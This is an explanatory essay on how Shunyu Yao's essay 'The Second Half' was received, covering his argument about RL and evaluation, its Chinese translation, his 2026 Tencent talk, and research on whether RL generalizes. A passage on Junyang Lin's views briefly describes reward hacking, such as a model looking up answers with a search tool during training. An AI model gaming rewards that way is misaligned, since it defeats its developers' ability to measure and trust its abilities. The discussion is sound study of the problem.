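# Reception and critiques of Shunyu Yao's "The Second Half"

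## What the essay argues

In April 2025 Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *The Second Half* on his personal website. He argues that AI has reached halftime. For decades, he writes, researchers competed to invent better training methods, and they succeeded so well that one general method now works on a very wide range of tasks. In the second half, he argues, choosing what AI should do and measuring whether it does it will matter more than inventing better training methods.

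The post is informal and takes about ten minutes to read. It grew out of a talk Yao gave in Stanford's course 224N and at Columbia. He had OpenAI's deep research, an internet research agent, read his slides and write a draft. By 14 April readers were arguing about the post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread titled *The Second Half* (2025).

Yao had worked on both methods and the tests that measure them. He did his doctorate at Princeton under Karthik Narasimhan and was due to defend his thesis on "language agents" in May 2024, according to Princeton University's *Shunyu Yao FPO* (2024). An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as using a browser or editing code. In his method ReAct, a language model reasons in words between actions. Another of his methods, Tree of Thoughts, connects a model's reasoning to planning, according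 to his abstract for Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Shunyu Yao* (2024).

Yao also helped build two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and tau-bench, which tests agents as they interact with a simulated user. He then joined OpenAI. By February 2025 his homepage listed two of the company's agent products among his work, deep research and the Computer-Using Agent. The Computer-Using Agent operates the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it (OpenAI, *Computer-Using Agent*, 2025).

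This background gives him both authority and a stake. Four of the twelve items on that homepage are benchmarks, so when he calls for the field to take evaluation more seriously, he is partly calling for more of what he already does. The essay also uses ReAct and tau-bench as examples. But he was interested in the subject more than a year before the essay, when his Princeton page (2024) listed recorded talks called "On Formulating and Evaluating Language Agents" and "Re-thinking Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Large Language Models". Together, the talks cover most of the essay's subject matter.

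Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨), who wrote the essay and has since moved to the Chinese company Tencent, shares the English spelling of his name with another AI researcher, 姚顺宇. The other Yao is a former theoretical physicist who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, according to his homepage.

### The vocabulary

Yao wrote for people in the field and left most of his terms undefined. Several readers in the Hacker News thread complained about the acronyms, and one asked what "RL" was.

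Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. A program that learns chess this way plays many games, gets a reward when it wins, and adjusts itself so that winning moves become more likely. In *The Second Half*, Yao divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and priors. The algorithm is the rule by which the system learns from its rewards. The environment is whatever the system acts in, such as a game or a web browser. Priors are what a model knows before RL starts. In today's models they come mostly from pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

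Yao's "recipe" combines large-scale language pre-training, scale in data and computing power, and reasoning and acting, trained with reinforcement learning. The unusual ingredient is reasoning, which Yao treats as one more kind of action an agent can take.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It reaches saturation when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. An evaluation setup is the broader set of test conditions: who interacts with the model, in what order the tasks come, and what counts as success. A much harder mathematics exam is a new benchmark, but the setup is unchanged if the model still answers one question at a time without interacting with anyone. Yao mainly criticizes setups. The usual setup makes the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which treats test tasks as independent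 draws from one distribution. The model attempts each task afresh, and researchers average the results.

### The argument, step by step

Yao does not number his points in *The Second Half*, but the reasoning comes apart into six steps.

1. In the first half, methods earned the prestige. A researcher devised a new model or training method, showed that it raised scores on some benchmark, and published. Then someone built a harder benchmark and the cycle began again. Yao thinks methods ranked above tasks because they were harder to come by: inventing an algorithm took real insight, whereas a benchmark usually took something people already do, such as translation or chess, and made a test of it. Methods also travelled further. The Transformer, a network design that first proved itself on translation, went on to drive progress in computer vision and reinforcement learning.

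2. Those methods added up to a general recipe. Reinforcement learning had long produced specialists, systems that mastered one game and could not transfer the skill to another. Now, Yao writes, it "finally generalizes". The same ingredients serve for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad-level mathematics, long-form question answering and the control of a computer by mouse and keyboard.

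3. The recipe makes improvement on benchmarks routine. Yao imagines a researcher whose new method for one task raises the score by 5%, while the next of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models raises it by 30% without anyone having aimed at that task. The percentages are an illustration, and he cites no measurement for them.

4. Harder benchmarks fall ever faster, a trend for which he points to a chart by his colleague Jason Wei. A tougher exam therefore buys less time with each round.

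5. Economic effects lag behind. AI has beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on the SAT and the bar exam, and yet, "judged by economics and GDP", the world has not changed much. Yao names this gap between AI's test results and its effect on the economy the utility problem, and considers it the most important problem in AI.

6. So researchers must rethink their evaluation setups. The usual ones differ from real work in basic ways. Yao's two examples are that an agent under test works without a human in the loop, and that it meets each task as if it had never seen the others.

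The utility problem gives the essay its direction because it identifies an important goal that researchers have not yet reached by raising benchmark scores. How quickly models master benchmarks explains only why the old cycle has lost its point. From that alone, a reader could conclude that AI research is nearly finished, or that everyone should build larger computers. Yao argues that the utility problem appears only now because, while models were weak, almost any gain in intelligence made them more useful, and unrealistic tests did little harm.

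Yao still sees a role for new methods, though at one point he asks what to do "if novel methods are no longer needed". He wants new setups partly so that researchers are "forced to invent new methods beyond the working recipe". In the cycle he proposes for the second half, researchers design a test around real-world usefulness, solve it with the recipe or with the recipe plus some new component, and start again. He dismisses incremental methods that gain a few points on a conventional benchmark. According to *The Second Half*, the best research still available is to find a realistic test that the recipe fails and then work out what is missing.

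Yao adds that the change calls for a different temperament, perhaps closer to a product manager's, and that people who make the change will get to build very large companies. His advice is for both entrepreneurs and academics, and he does not always distinguish between them.

### What the citation counts can show

Yao argues mostly from examples and recollection, but he gives numbers for the first step. In the Stanford course, he asked for the most impactful AI papers and got the answers he expected: the Transformer, AlexNet and GPT-3. All of them are methods or models rather than benchmarks. He then compares two of these papers with the benchmarks on which they became known.

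AlexNet is the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to take up deep learning. Yao considers ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind the contest, arguably the most impactful benchmark of all, yet it has less than a third of AlexNet's citations. The Transformer's main benchmark was WMT'14, a set of translation tasks from a 2014 workshop. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes those tasks. Yao puts that report at about 1,300 citations and the Transformer paper at more than 160,000.

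The ImageNet fraction is the less certain of these figures because Yao does not say where his counts come from or which ImageNet paper he means. He could mean the 2009 paper that introduced the collection or a 2015 paper on the contest. A February 2024 list, Exaly's *Li Fei-Fei* (2024), gives them 29,755 and 24,215 citations, so including the second nearly doubles the total. These numbers neither confirm nor refute "less than a third", since Exaly and Google Scholar can count differently and a Google Scholar count for AlexNet is therefore not comparable. The WMT'14 gap is far too wide for such choices to close, but the comparison is still somewhat uneven. The report came out of the ninth workshop in a series, and a researcher who used another year's test would cite that year's report, while people who have never worked on translation also cite the Transformer paper.

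The numbers are good enough as evidence of prestige, and other literature supports the same conclusion. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a long habit in machine learning of undervaluing work on datasets, often by regarding it as mere engineering. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks to help change this, and a coding benchmark that Yao co-wrote appeared there in 2023. The pattern is not limited to AI. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that papers contributing data to a conference on mining software repositories typically drew fewer citations than the other papers there, by both median and average.

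Yao also says that turning human tasks into benchmarks took "not much insight or even engineering", and citation counts have no bearing on that claim. ImageNet is an awkward case for it. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators began the dataset in 2007 and ended up with more than 14 million labelled images in some 22,000 categories, whereas training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards. The comparison is unfair to AlexNet because it leaves out the years of earlier work on neural networks, but it does suggest that ImageNet, though less cited, was not the easier contribution.

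Citations are also a poor guide to value, at least when one piece of work depends on another. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised AlexNet, had rejected an earlier image dataset as too small before a colleague recommended the ImageNet challenge to him. His group could not have made its case without a dataset that large. A later author who cites only AlexNet gives ImageNet no credit for making that possible.

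None of this weakens the argument much. The first step depends only on the premise that the field rewarded methods more than tasks, which the counts support. Yao's explanation, that the field did so because methods were harder and more general, rests on his examples.

### Three claims that readers disputed

People who responded to *The Second Half* disputed three claims from later in the essay, but few questioned its history of which AI work earned prestige.

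One claim in "The Second Half" is that a single recipe exists. In its modest form, this means that the same few ingredients work across tasks that researchers used to treat as separate specialities. Yao often goes further, writing that the recipe has "essentially standardized" the work of raising benchmark scores, with little need for new ideas, and that it is "guaranteed to work" under the usual test assumptions. A reader could accept the modest claim without accepting the guarantee.

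"The Second Half" also argues that benchmark saturation should change what researchers do. Yao says they should stop responding with harder benchmarks of the same type. The fact that models master benchmarks quickly doesn't justify this advice by itself, but Yao adds that the habit is inertia. After a great success with one exam, people naturally write a harder one and never ask whether an exam was the right test.

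The last claim is that evaluation setups are the root of the utility problem. Yao is more careful here than with his other claims, saying the root cause "might be deceptively simple". He offers no economic data beyond the remark about GDP, and he does not discuss other reasons a capable technology might take time to show up in output, such as how quickly firms adopt it. He also assumes, without stating it, that AI gets good at whatever researchers choose to measure, so more realistic tests would eventually produce more useful systems.

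## How the essay spread and what "second half" came to mean

### The first readers

The Hacker News thread *The Second Half* of 14 April 2025 had 37 comments, eleven of them about abbreviations. One reader tried to follow how Yao was using "RL", ran into more undefined terms and gave up. Another hoped it stood for "Rocket Launcher". In one useful exchange, someone asked what "i.i.d." meant, and another reader explained the term and Yao's objection to it.

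Another five comments compare source code with English prose and never return to the essay. Among the rest, one person listed Yao's credentials for readers who knew the field but not him, and another dismissed the post as hype. One reader quoted the passage on the utility problem and took it to mean that investors had paid for AI and would soon want returns rather than better benchmark scores. Another largely agreed with Yao, and had long thought that the problem was the game an algorithm plays rather than the algorithm itself. Others objected to his claims about the recipe and benchmarks. The thread is a weak measure of the essay's influence because it is short and hardly anyone in it discusses Yao's main proposal, which is to change evaluation setups.

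The essay also spread through newsletters. *The Second Half of AI*, a June 2025 item in a weekly newsletter, uses a chart of benchmark results to argue that the "leaderboard race" is winding down and that AI has therefore reached halftime. It repeats Yao's question about what AI should do and his point about the gap between test scores and GDP.

### The essay in Chinese

A full Chinese translation, *人工智能的下半场* (2025) ("The Second Half of Artificial Intelligence"), appeared on CSDN, a site for software developers, with key passages in bold and the English original underneath. The translator dated the essay to 25 April 2025, but Hacker News readers were already arguing about it eleven days earlier. A copy at a second CSDN address repeats the error. BestHub's profile of Yao, *How Shunyu Yao is Shaping the Second Half of AI with Agents*, dates the essay to April 2024, which is impossible because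 the essay mentions R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

The translation is readable and mostly faithful, but some of its word choices affect the argument.

| Yao's English | CSDN translation | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "halftime" | 中场 | mid-game, or midfield |
| "a working recipe" | 可行方法 | a workable method |
| "existing evaluation setups" | 现有的评估方法 | existing evaluation methods |
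| "new methods" | 新方法 | new methods |
| "laugh at your hallucinations" | 嘲笑你的幻想 | mock your fantasies |
| "billion or trillion dollar companies" | 数十亿甚至数千亿美元的公司 | companies worth billions or even hundreds of billions of dollars |

The easiest loss to spot in the translation is Yao's joke about hallucinations. He joked that a year earlier most AI researchers would have treated a prediction of today's models as the sort of thing a faulty language model makes up. The Chinese technical term for such an error is 幻觉, but the translator chose 幻想, an ordinary word for a fantasy. At least one other Chinese version uses the same word. It also translates "training" as 培训, which usually means training people, instead of 训练, the term for training models. A reader could therefore think the claim that evaluation now matters more than training is about training staff.

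The use of 方法 ("method") is more misleading. Yao's argument depends on distinguishing the recipe, new methods and evaluation setups, but the CSDN translation at some point uses 方法 for all three. In its version of Yao's central proposal, researchers should question existing evaluation methods and create new evaluation methods, so that they are forced to invent new methods. The translator later switches to 配方, a literal "recipe", and eventually to 评估设置 for setups, which lets a patient reader recover the distinction, but someone who only skims the opening will miss it.

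In 2025, the translator's short introduction already summarized Yao's thesis in a way that would suit a business audience. It describes the second half as defining problems, finding practical problems that AI can solve, and measuring the practical value of the solution. This is accurate, but it omits the complaints about how researchers run their tests, which take up much of the essay's last part.

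### The Tencent talk of June 2026

In a September 2025 profile of Yao, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI called the post extremely popular inside and outside AI circles. He joined Tencent in December, where he is chief AI scientist and runs the group that builds its Hunyuan language models. In January he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that also drew technical leaders from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

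An on-stage interview at Tencent Cloud's AI conference in Beijing on 5 June 2026 brought the phrase back into the news. Dowson Tong, the senior executive who runs Tencent's cloud business, interviewed Yao for about 45 minutes. He opened by asking why Yao had chosen Tencent for the second half and what he thought mattered most in it. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) includes an English transcript translated by Google's Gemini.

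Yao began by complaining that the term "second half" was 有点被滥用了, as quoted in *姚顺雨答：腾讯AI真的慢了吗？* (夕小瑶科技说, 2026). Gemini translates this as "a bit overused", but 滥用 is harsher than "overuse", and "somewhat abused" is closer. Tencent's title for the session, "The Second Half of Tencent's AI", was a fair example.

He then traced the idea to his blog post and restated it. For decades, he said, the important thing in AI was to find good methods. Those methods have matured into a "universal hammer", and the harder job now is to find good problems. He said Tencent has many problems and products. Products show where a model can create value, and they give an agent ways to act. Without a food-delivery tool, for example, an agent cannot order food. He put the most emphasis on context, the raw information about what a person or a company is doing. He argued that as models get better at turning complicated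 input into useful output, a company's advantage often depends on whether it has the input. He had said something similar at AGI-Next in January.

Several outlets focused on Tencent's supply of problems. 界面's *姚顺雨回应为何选择腾讯* (2026), a report from the news site Jiemian, pairs the scarcity of problems with Tencent's supply of them in its headline. The technology account 节点AI (2026), in *汤道生问腾讯AI慢不慢*, calls that supply the core reason Yao took the job. Yao himself had ranked it second, after the company's culture. He said executives had been frank with him about what was going badly, and that Tencent runs on trust rather than on metrics alone. 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026), from the business site Caijing, gives the two reasons in Yao's order.

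Tong also asked what matters most in the second half. Yao answered that he wants to build a long-term organisation in China devoted to artificial general intelligence, an answer about neither problems nor evaluation. He wants the organisation to balance work on the foundations of model training, products, and exploratory research, which he thinks China does too little of.

The longest part of the conversation was about what Tencent calls co-design, in which product teams and model teams develop their work together. Yao described sending his strongest post-training engineers (post-training follows pre-training and includes RL) to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, before his own team's pre-trained model was ready. Many of the engineers did not see why, and he told them that the company would need Yuanbao's daily users later, when it developed its own models. This was his most concrete example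 of what a supply of good problems means in practice. A live product brings in data and requests that researchers in a laboratory would not think of, but someone has to keep the product running to get them.

Near the end, Tong asked whether Tencent had been slow in AI. Yao replied that he should be the one asking, and said Tencent had taken detours, which he thought normal for a first attempt. He described AI as a long game whose second half has only just begun, and predicted that it will branch out rather than follow the single line from pre-training to coding agents that everyone now copies. He compared the present to the personal computer in the 1970s and said a world in which ChatGPT and Claude were the only super-apps would be bleak. In the second half, he said, it matters more to be honest with oneself, respond to feedback and stay patient.

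Within one conversation, Yao used "second half" to mean first a change in what is difficult about AI research and, by the end, a stage in a contest that Tencent could still win.

### Whether the meaning changed

夕小瑶科技说 compares the talk with the essay. According to the account, Yao said while at OpenAI that the second half begins when evaluation (评测, a word close to "testing and rating") becomes more important than training. The account presents the June definition as a different one. The summary on Huxiu, the business site that reposted the article, goes further and calls it a redefinition.

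That claim is too strong. In June Yao repeated, almost intact, the essay's sentence saying that AI will "shift focus from solving problems to defining problems", but left out the next sentence, on evaluation and training. Later in the talk, he still called getting evaluation right the most critical part of post-training, and criticised the habit of chasing leaderboards. Tong also discussed evaluation, saying that a product comes out inconsistent if its team likes some behaviour that the evaluation does not recognise. The product side of the argument is not new either, because the 2025 essay already recommends thinking like a product manager.

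Yao's account of why the problems are hard to find did change. In the essay the obstacle is inertia, which a graduate student with no users could overcome by designing a better test. In June the obstacle was access, because a good problem comes with context, a working environment and a product people use every day, and a graduate student has none of these. The wording also changed from "defining" a problem to "finding" one. In the essay, defining a task for an AI system includes deciding what counts as success, which a person can leave open when finding a problem.

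This version suits Tencent well, as commentators noticed. 节点AI praises the company's products, from QQ and WeChat to office software, as a scarce supply of problems to solve. The columnist Tang Chen (唐辰同学, 2026) follows the same reasoning with less enthusiasm in *姚顺雨，给出腾讯AI“隆中对”*. If good problems are scarce, the company with rich products and context has the advantage, and Tang thinks Tencent's best problem is WeChat, with its 1.4 billion users. Yet nobody mentioned WeChat on stage, and the people who decide its future were not there. Tang therefore calls the talk a low-budget version of the *Longzhong* plan, a famous grand strategy that an adviser presented to a future Chinese ruler, because it explained how Tencent would compete but not where. Tang also found it awkward that a senior executive played host to his younger colleague, and took Tencent's repeated answers to the charge of slowness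 as a sign of anxiety.

Neither commentator accuses Yao of bending the idea to fit his employer, and the evidence would not support that accusation. By his own account, the idea influenced his choice of employer. He thought good problems were becoming scarce, so he went where there were many. The June version of this account deserves a little less weight because he gave it at a conference where Tencent shows off its AI products, in answer to a question about why he had chosen the company.

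### The phrase without the argument

Most of the coverage took up Yao's second, looser use of the phrase. In the two Chinese accounts that quote his reply about slowness at length, he says only that the second half has just begun. Deng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post* report *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*, gives this as "the second half of the race". Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*, also have him talk of a race. Chinese outlets made similar additions. A *21st Century Business Herald* item, 新浪财经's *姚顺雨称AI下半场会有源源不断的机会* (2026), refers to the second half of "AI competition". Shenzhen's television station, in 新浪财经's *姚顺雨回应腾讯慢了 AI是一个长期游戏 下半场才刚吹哨* (2026), added a referee blowing the whistle. These additions are small, and Yao himself had called AI a long game, but a reader who met the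 phrase only in these reports would think it meant that rival companies are entering a new stage, and would have no reason to connect it with how researchers test models.

节点AI's account reversed the argument. Yao had said that the important thing in the past was how to solve problems and find good methods, which is how the essay describes the first half. 节点AI applies those words to the future, saying that solving problems and finding good methods matter more in the second half, and describes the second half in a section heading as a contest of problem-solving ability.

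By July writers were using the phrase in ways that had little to do with Yao. 产业家 (2026), in *AI进入下半场*, condenses Stanford's annual AI Index report for Chinese business readers. It defines the first half as competition over model capability and technical breakthroughs, and the second as competition over infrastructure, real-world uses, commercial efficiency and public trust. Like Yao, 产业家 thinks that benchmarks are wearing out and that usefulness should count for more. But its headline lists computing power among the things that are now truly scarce, while 节点AI, explaining Yao's version three weeks earlier, had written that computing power was no longer scarce. Both could use the phrase because by then it meant little more than "what matters next".

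Chinese readers may have been ready to hear it that way. In 2016 Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery and services company Meituan, popularised the idea that China's internet had entered its 下半场. He meant that easy growth from new users was ending and that companies would have to go deeper into the industries they served. His idea was about business strategy, which makes it closer to the June coverage than to the essay. It is unclear whether it shaped how people read Yao. 夕小瑶科技说 and 财经网 trace the AI phrase only to Yao's blog. 唐辰同学 mentions Wang, but only because Meituan's assistant was about to join Yuanbao. Because the older usage exists, a Chinese article with 下半场 in its title may not be responding to Yao.

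## Is there one general recipe?

Yao's second half begins only if the recipe is as general as he thinks. "One recipe" can mean that researchers now use the same training procedure for tasks that once needed separate ones, even if each task still needs its own data. It can also mean that a model trained on some tasks becomes good at others without any data prepared for them. Or it can mean that the field no longer needs new methods. Yao moves between these meanings, and most of the evidence bears on only one or two of them.

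### Why Yao thinks priors were missing

Yao writes in *The Second Half* that for decades RL researchers worked on the algorithm and treated the environment and the priors as fixed or minimal. They then found that an algorithm often did well only in the environment where it was developed. OpenAI therefore planned to turn the internet and the computer into a kind of game and solve it with good algorithms. It made great progress on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or navigate the web, and agents that worked in one domain did not work in another.

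Yao thinks the missing piece was prior knowledge. An agent that starts from nothing has to discover by trial and error that a locked chest needs a key, whereas a language model has already learned about keys from text during pre-training. This knowledge let OpenAI turn its models into a web agent, WebGPT, and a chat agent, ChatGPT.

Knowledge alone did not carry over to games or computer control, as Yao had found in 2019 when he trained GPT-2 to play text adventures. His agent, CALM, needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. Yao decided that people do much better at unfamiliar games because they can think as well as act, so he counts reasoning as an action. A player can open chest 3, but can also reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked box may contain one.

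In classical RL theory, treating thoughts as actions looks like a terrible idea, and Yao explains why with an example. Suppose one of two boxes holds $1 million and the other is empty. A random pick is worth $500,000 on average. With n more empty boxes, it is worth $1,000,000/(n+2). That is $100,000 with eight extra boxes and $1,000 with 998, and it approaches zero as n grows. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because an agent can have infinitely many of them and none directly changes the world.

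The calculation assumes that the agent picks at random, but a pre-trained model does not. Yao's intuitive explanation is that you have seen the empty boxes all your life, in all kinds of games, and that choosing them prepares you to find the money in any given game. Pre-training makes sensible thoughts much more likely than useless ones, so the number of useless ones hardly matters. The agent can also think before choosing a box, so a thought doesn't use up its pick.

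Yao calls the effect "a really magical thing" and apologises for not fully making sense of it. The analogy explains why adding reasoning need not paralyse an agent, but not how much a model that has learned to reason in one kind of task will improve at another.

Yao argues that once the priors and the reasoning are in place, the algorithm may be "the most trivial part". This underlies his contrast between a special method's 5% gain and the next general model's 30%. The special method may work as intended and still be a poor use of a year. But the comparison depends heavily on his condition that the general model improves "without explicitly targeting" the task. If the company had bought training data for that kind of task, the 30% gain would be evidence that the procedure works when someone supplies the data, but little evidence of transfer.

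### What the first readers objected to

The most detailed objection in the Hacker News thread on *The Second Half* came from a programmer who thought RL did not completely "work" yet. The programmer said that Claude, Anthropic's model, could write a small project but became confused as the project grew. They doubted that a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, would fix this, because models missed crucial details even when given all the code and then got more confused while trying to fix the resulting errors.

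That was a fair description in April 2025, but it is much less accurate now. In June 2026 Dowson Tong said that AI was generating the vast majority of his engineers' code, according to a transcript published by Sinica. Tong sells AI products, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The complaint about reliability is still more accurate, since Tong's engineers periodically step in to guide and correct the AI.

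Another reader was unsure how far the approach would extend beyond mathematics and code, and suggested robotics as a promising next step. Someone replied that feedback in robotics is many orders of magnitude slower. A program can check a sum or run code in moments, whereas a robot has to carry out a physical movement. Simulations are faster, but a robot trained in one learns the simulation's artificial physics.

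This objection has held up better. Junyang Lin, who had led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made much the same point in March 2026 without mentioning Yao. He wrote that RL on language models needs feedback that is "deterministic, stable, and scalable", which is why mathematics, code and logic became central to it. He expects the next bottlenecks to be building good environments and preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For instance, a model with a search tool might look up the answers during training. Yao lists creative writing among the tasks the recipe can tackle, but no program can check the answer there, and he gives no evidence that the recipe works for it.

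A third objection was that "solving" Dota is a huge overstatement. OpenAI's system had very fast reflexes and played a cut-down version of the game that, by the commenter's estimate, needed about 5% of the skills of a full match. The professionals who faced it had no time to learn its habits. Someone replied that strange play was a strength, since we want AI to find unexpected approaches. Either way, the objection does little harm to Yao's argument, because he uses Dota as an example of the older RL, whose skills did not transfer. A weaker result would only make that approach look worse.

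### Skills trained one at a time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, never mentions Yao, but he attacks the idea that these models transfer what they learn. He describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. Since the labs are paying for the environments, he infers that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

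Robotics is his clearest case. People can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely after very little practice, so he thinks the hardware is good enough and robots still need a system that learns as people do. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect examples of folding laundry and picking up dishes.

Patel considers the reply that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company or laboratory. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such judgement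 in every laboratory.

One commenter on his essay made the good counter-argument that training in enough varied environments might give agents a general ability to act, much as pre-training gave models common sense. These agents could then adapt to new situations by taking notes as they go. A large group of agents could also identify which skills it lacked and build the training environments itself. It might need a thousand times more data than a person, but with tens of thousands of copies working, it could still learn faster.

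If the labs do train skills one at a time, they still use the same procedure for each, so Patel's evidence supports the most modest reading of Yao's claim. It also counts against transfer between skills, but less than Patel suggests, because purchases alone don't show why a company pays for Excel training. Its model may be bad at Excel, or the model may already be decent and customers want it to be excellent.

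### The price of more reinforcement learning

Yao also writes that the recipe "scales" well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, independently tested a related idea. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he writes that developers typically need 10,000 times more computing power for RL training to match the gain from 100 times more inference, the computing a model does while it answers. The factor for RL is the square of the factor for inference.

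Ord took this from OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 100 times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. He thinks RL looked inexpensive because it started as such a small share of the training cost. When RL is 1% of that cost, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded that most further gains from this approach would have to come from letting models think for longer, which makes every use of them more expensive.

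One reader replied that long thinking need not remain a running cost, because a developer can let a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more directly. The same reader objected that comparisons between released models don't separate the effects of changes to the base model, the later training and the test settings. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on RL scaling is thin. Ord had to work from the slopes of OpenAI's best-known chart because OpenAI had removed the numbers from its computing axis.

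These replies weaken Ord's forecast more than his measurement. Even if the measurement is right, a single training procedure could still work across tasks, because a method can be both general and expensive. But the measurement counts against the idea that the field can stop inventing methods. If more of the same training becomes unaffordable, someone has to find a cheaper way to train, and turning long thinking into training data is itself a method that someone had to work out.

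### New abilities or old ones

Many technical papers examine whether RL teaches a language model anything new or only makes it better at using what it already has. Most concern RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute in the same month that Yao's essay appeared, and independently of it.

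They compared models before and after RL by giving each model many tries at every problem. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If the model has probability p of success on each try, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on only 1% of tries therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 tries.

The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on mathematics, code and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9% more of the problems than the RL-trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning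 for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes a model find good reasoning paths more often, but that the base model could already find them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think the many-tries score hides real gains. RL typically gives a model a few tries at each training problem, say eight. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 tries, so more training on that problem cannot raise the 256-try score. The extra training can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. In their experiment with a small mathematics model, the last three-quarters of training raised the one-try score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut the 256-try score from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed on all eight tries, the 256-try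 score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The base model may already have been able to solve some of them.

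Researchers who look inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were not appreciably active early in RL but were clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since a model could develop a few new features while still representing arithmetic errors the same way.

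The most useful recent account is *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), in which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues try to explain why each camp gets the results it does. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes common and others rare, and then applied RL. The range of images it could classify shrank, but this did not happen when RL started from a random network. RL on the rare classes widened the range at first, until the network began to forget the common ones. Language models showed a similar pattern. RL on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did most to extend what a model could do, but long training on them made it worse at easy ones. So RL tends to sharpen existing skills in areas the base model already knows well, such as mathematics, and can add new ones where it starts out weak.

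Yao credits priors with finally making RL work, but Nguyen and colleagues find that priors also keep the model close to what it has already learned.

The dispute is only a limited challenge to the recipe, because pre-training is one of the ingredients. The combination still works if RL only draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training, and Yao had already written that the priors may matter more than the algorithm. Yue and colleagues found that six popular RL algorithms performed much alike, as Yao would expect. But they also found that all six were far from making full use of the base model, and they called for better forms of RL, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method is finished.

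The recipe is weakest on transfer to other kinds of tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general question answering than with problems whose answers a program can check. It also notes that some gains on optimisation problems come from superficial shortcuts.

### What recent successes support

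Most of these experiments used small models. By late 2026, the strongest systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which makes a strict ceiling hard to believe in. A computer could check the proofs line by line, and the models cannot have copied them from their training text, because nobody had written them before. A defender of the ceiling could say that the base model would have found them eventually, but that claim has no practical meaning if it would take more tries than anyone could ever run.

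These successes are strong evidence that one broad approach can go very far in mathematics and software. They don't do much to show that it transfers to other fields, because answers are easiest to check in these two and developers have concentrated their training there. They also can't show that Yao's recipe needed no additions, since the companies don't publish full accounts of how they train their best models.

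### The universal hammer

Yao's remarks from 2026 fit the modest reading best. In the June interview with Tong, he contrasted his "universal hammer", pre-training plus post-training, with AlphaGo, which could play only board games, and with older translation models, which could only translate. He said there were no secrets in building a large model, and that the algorithm is relatively simple once the infrastructure and data are right.

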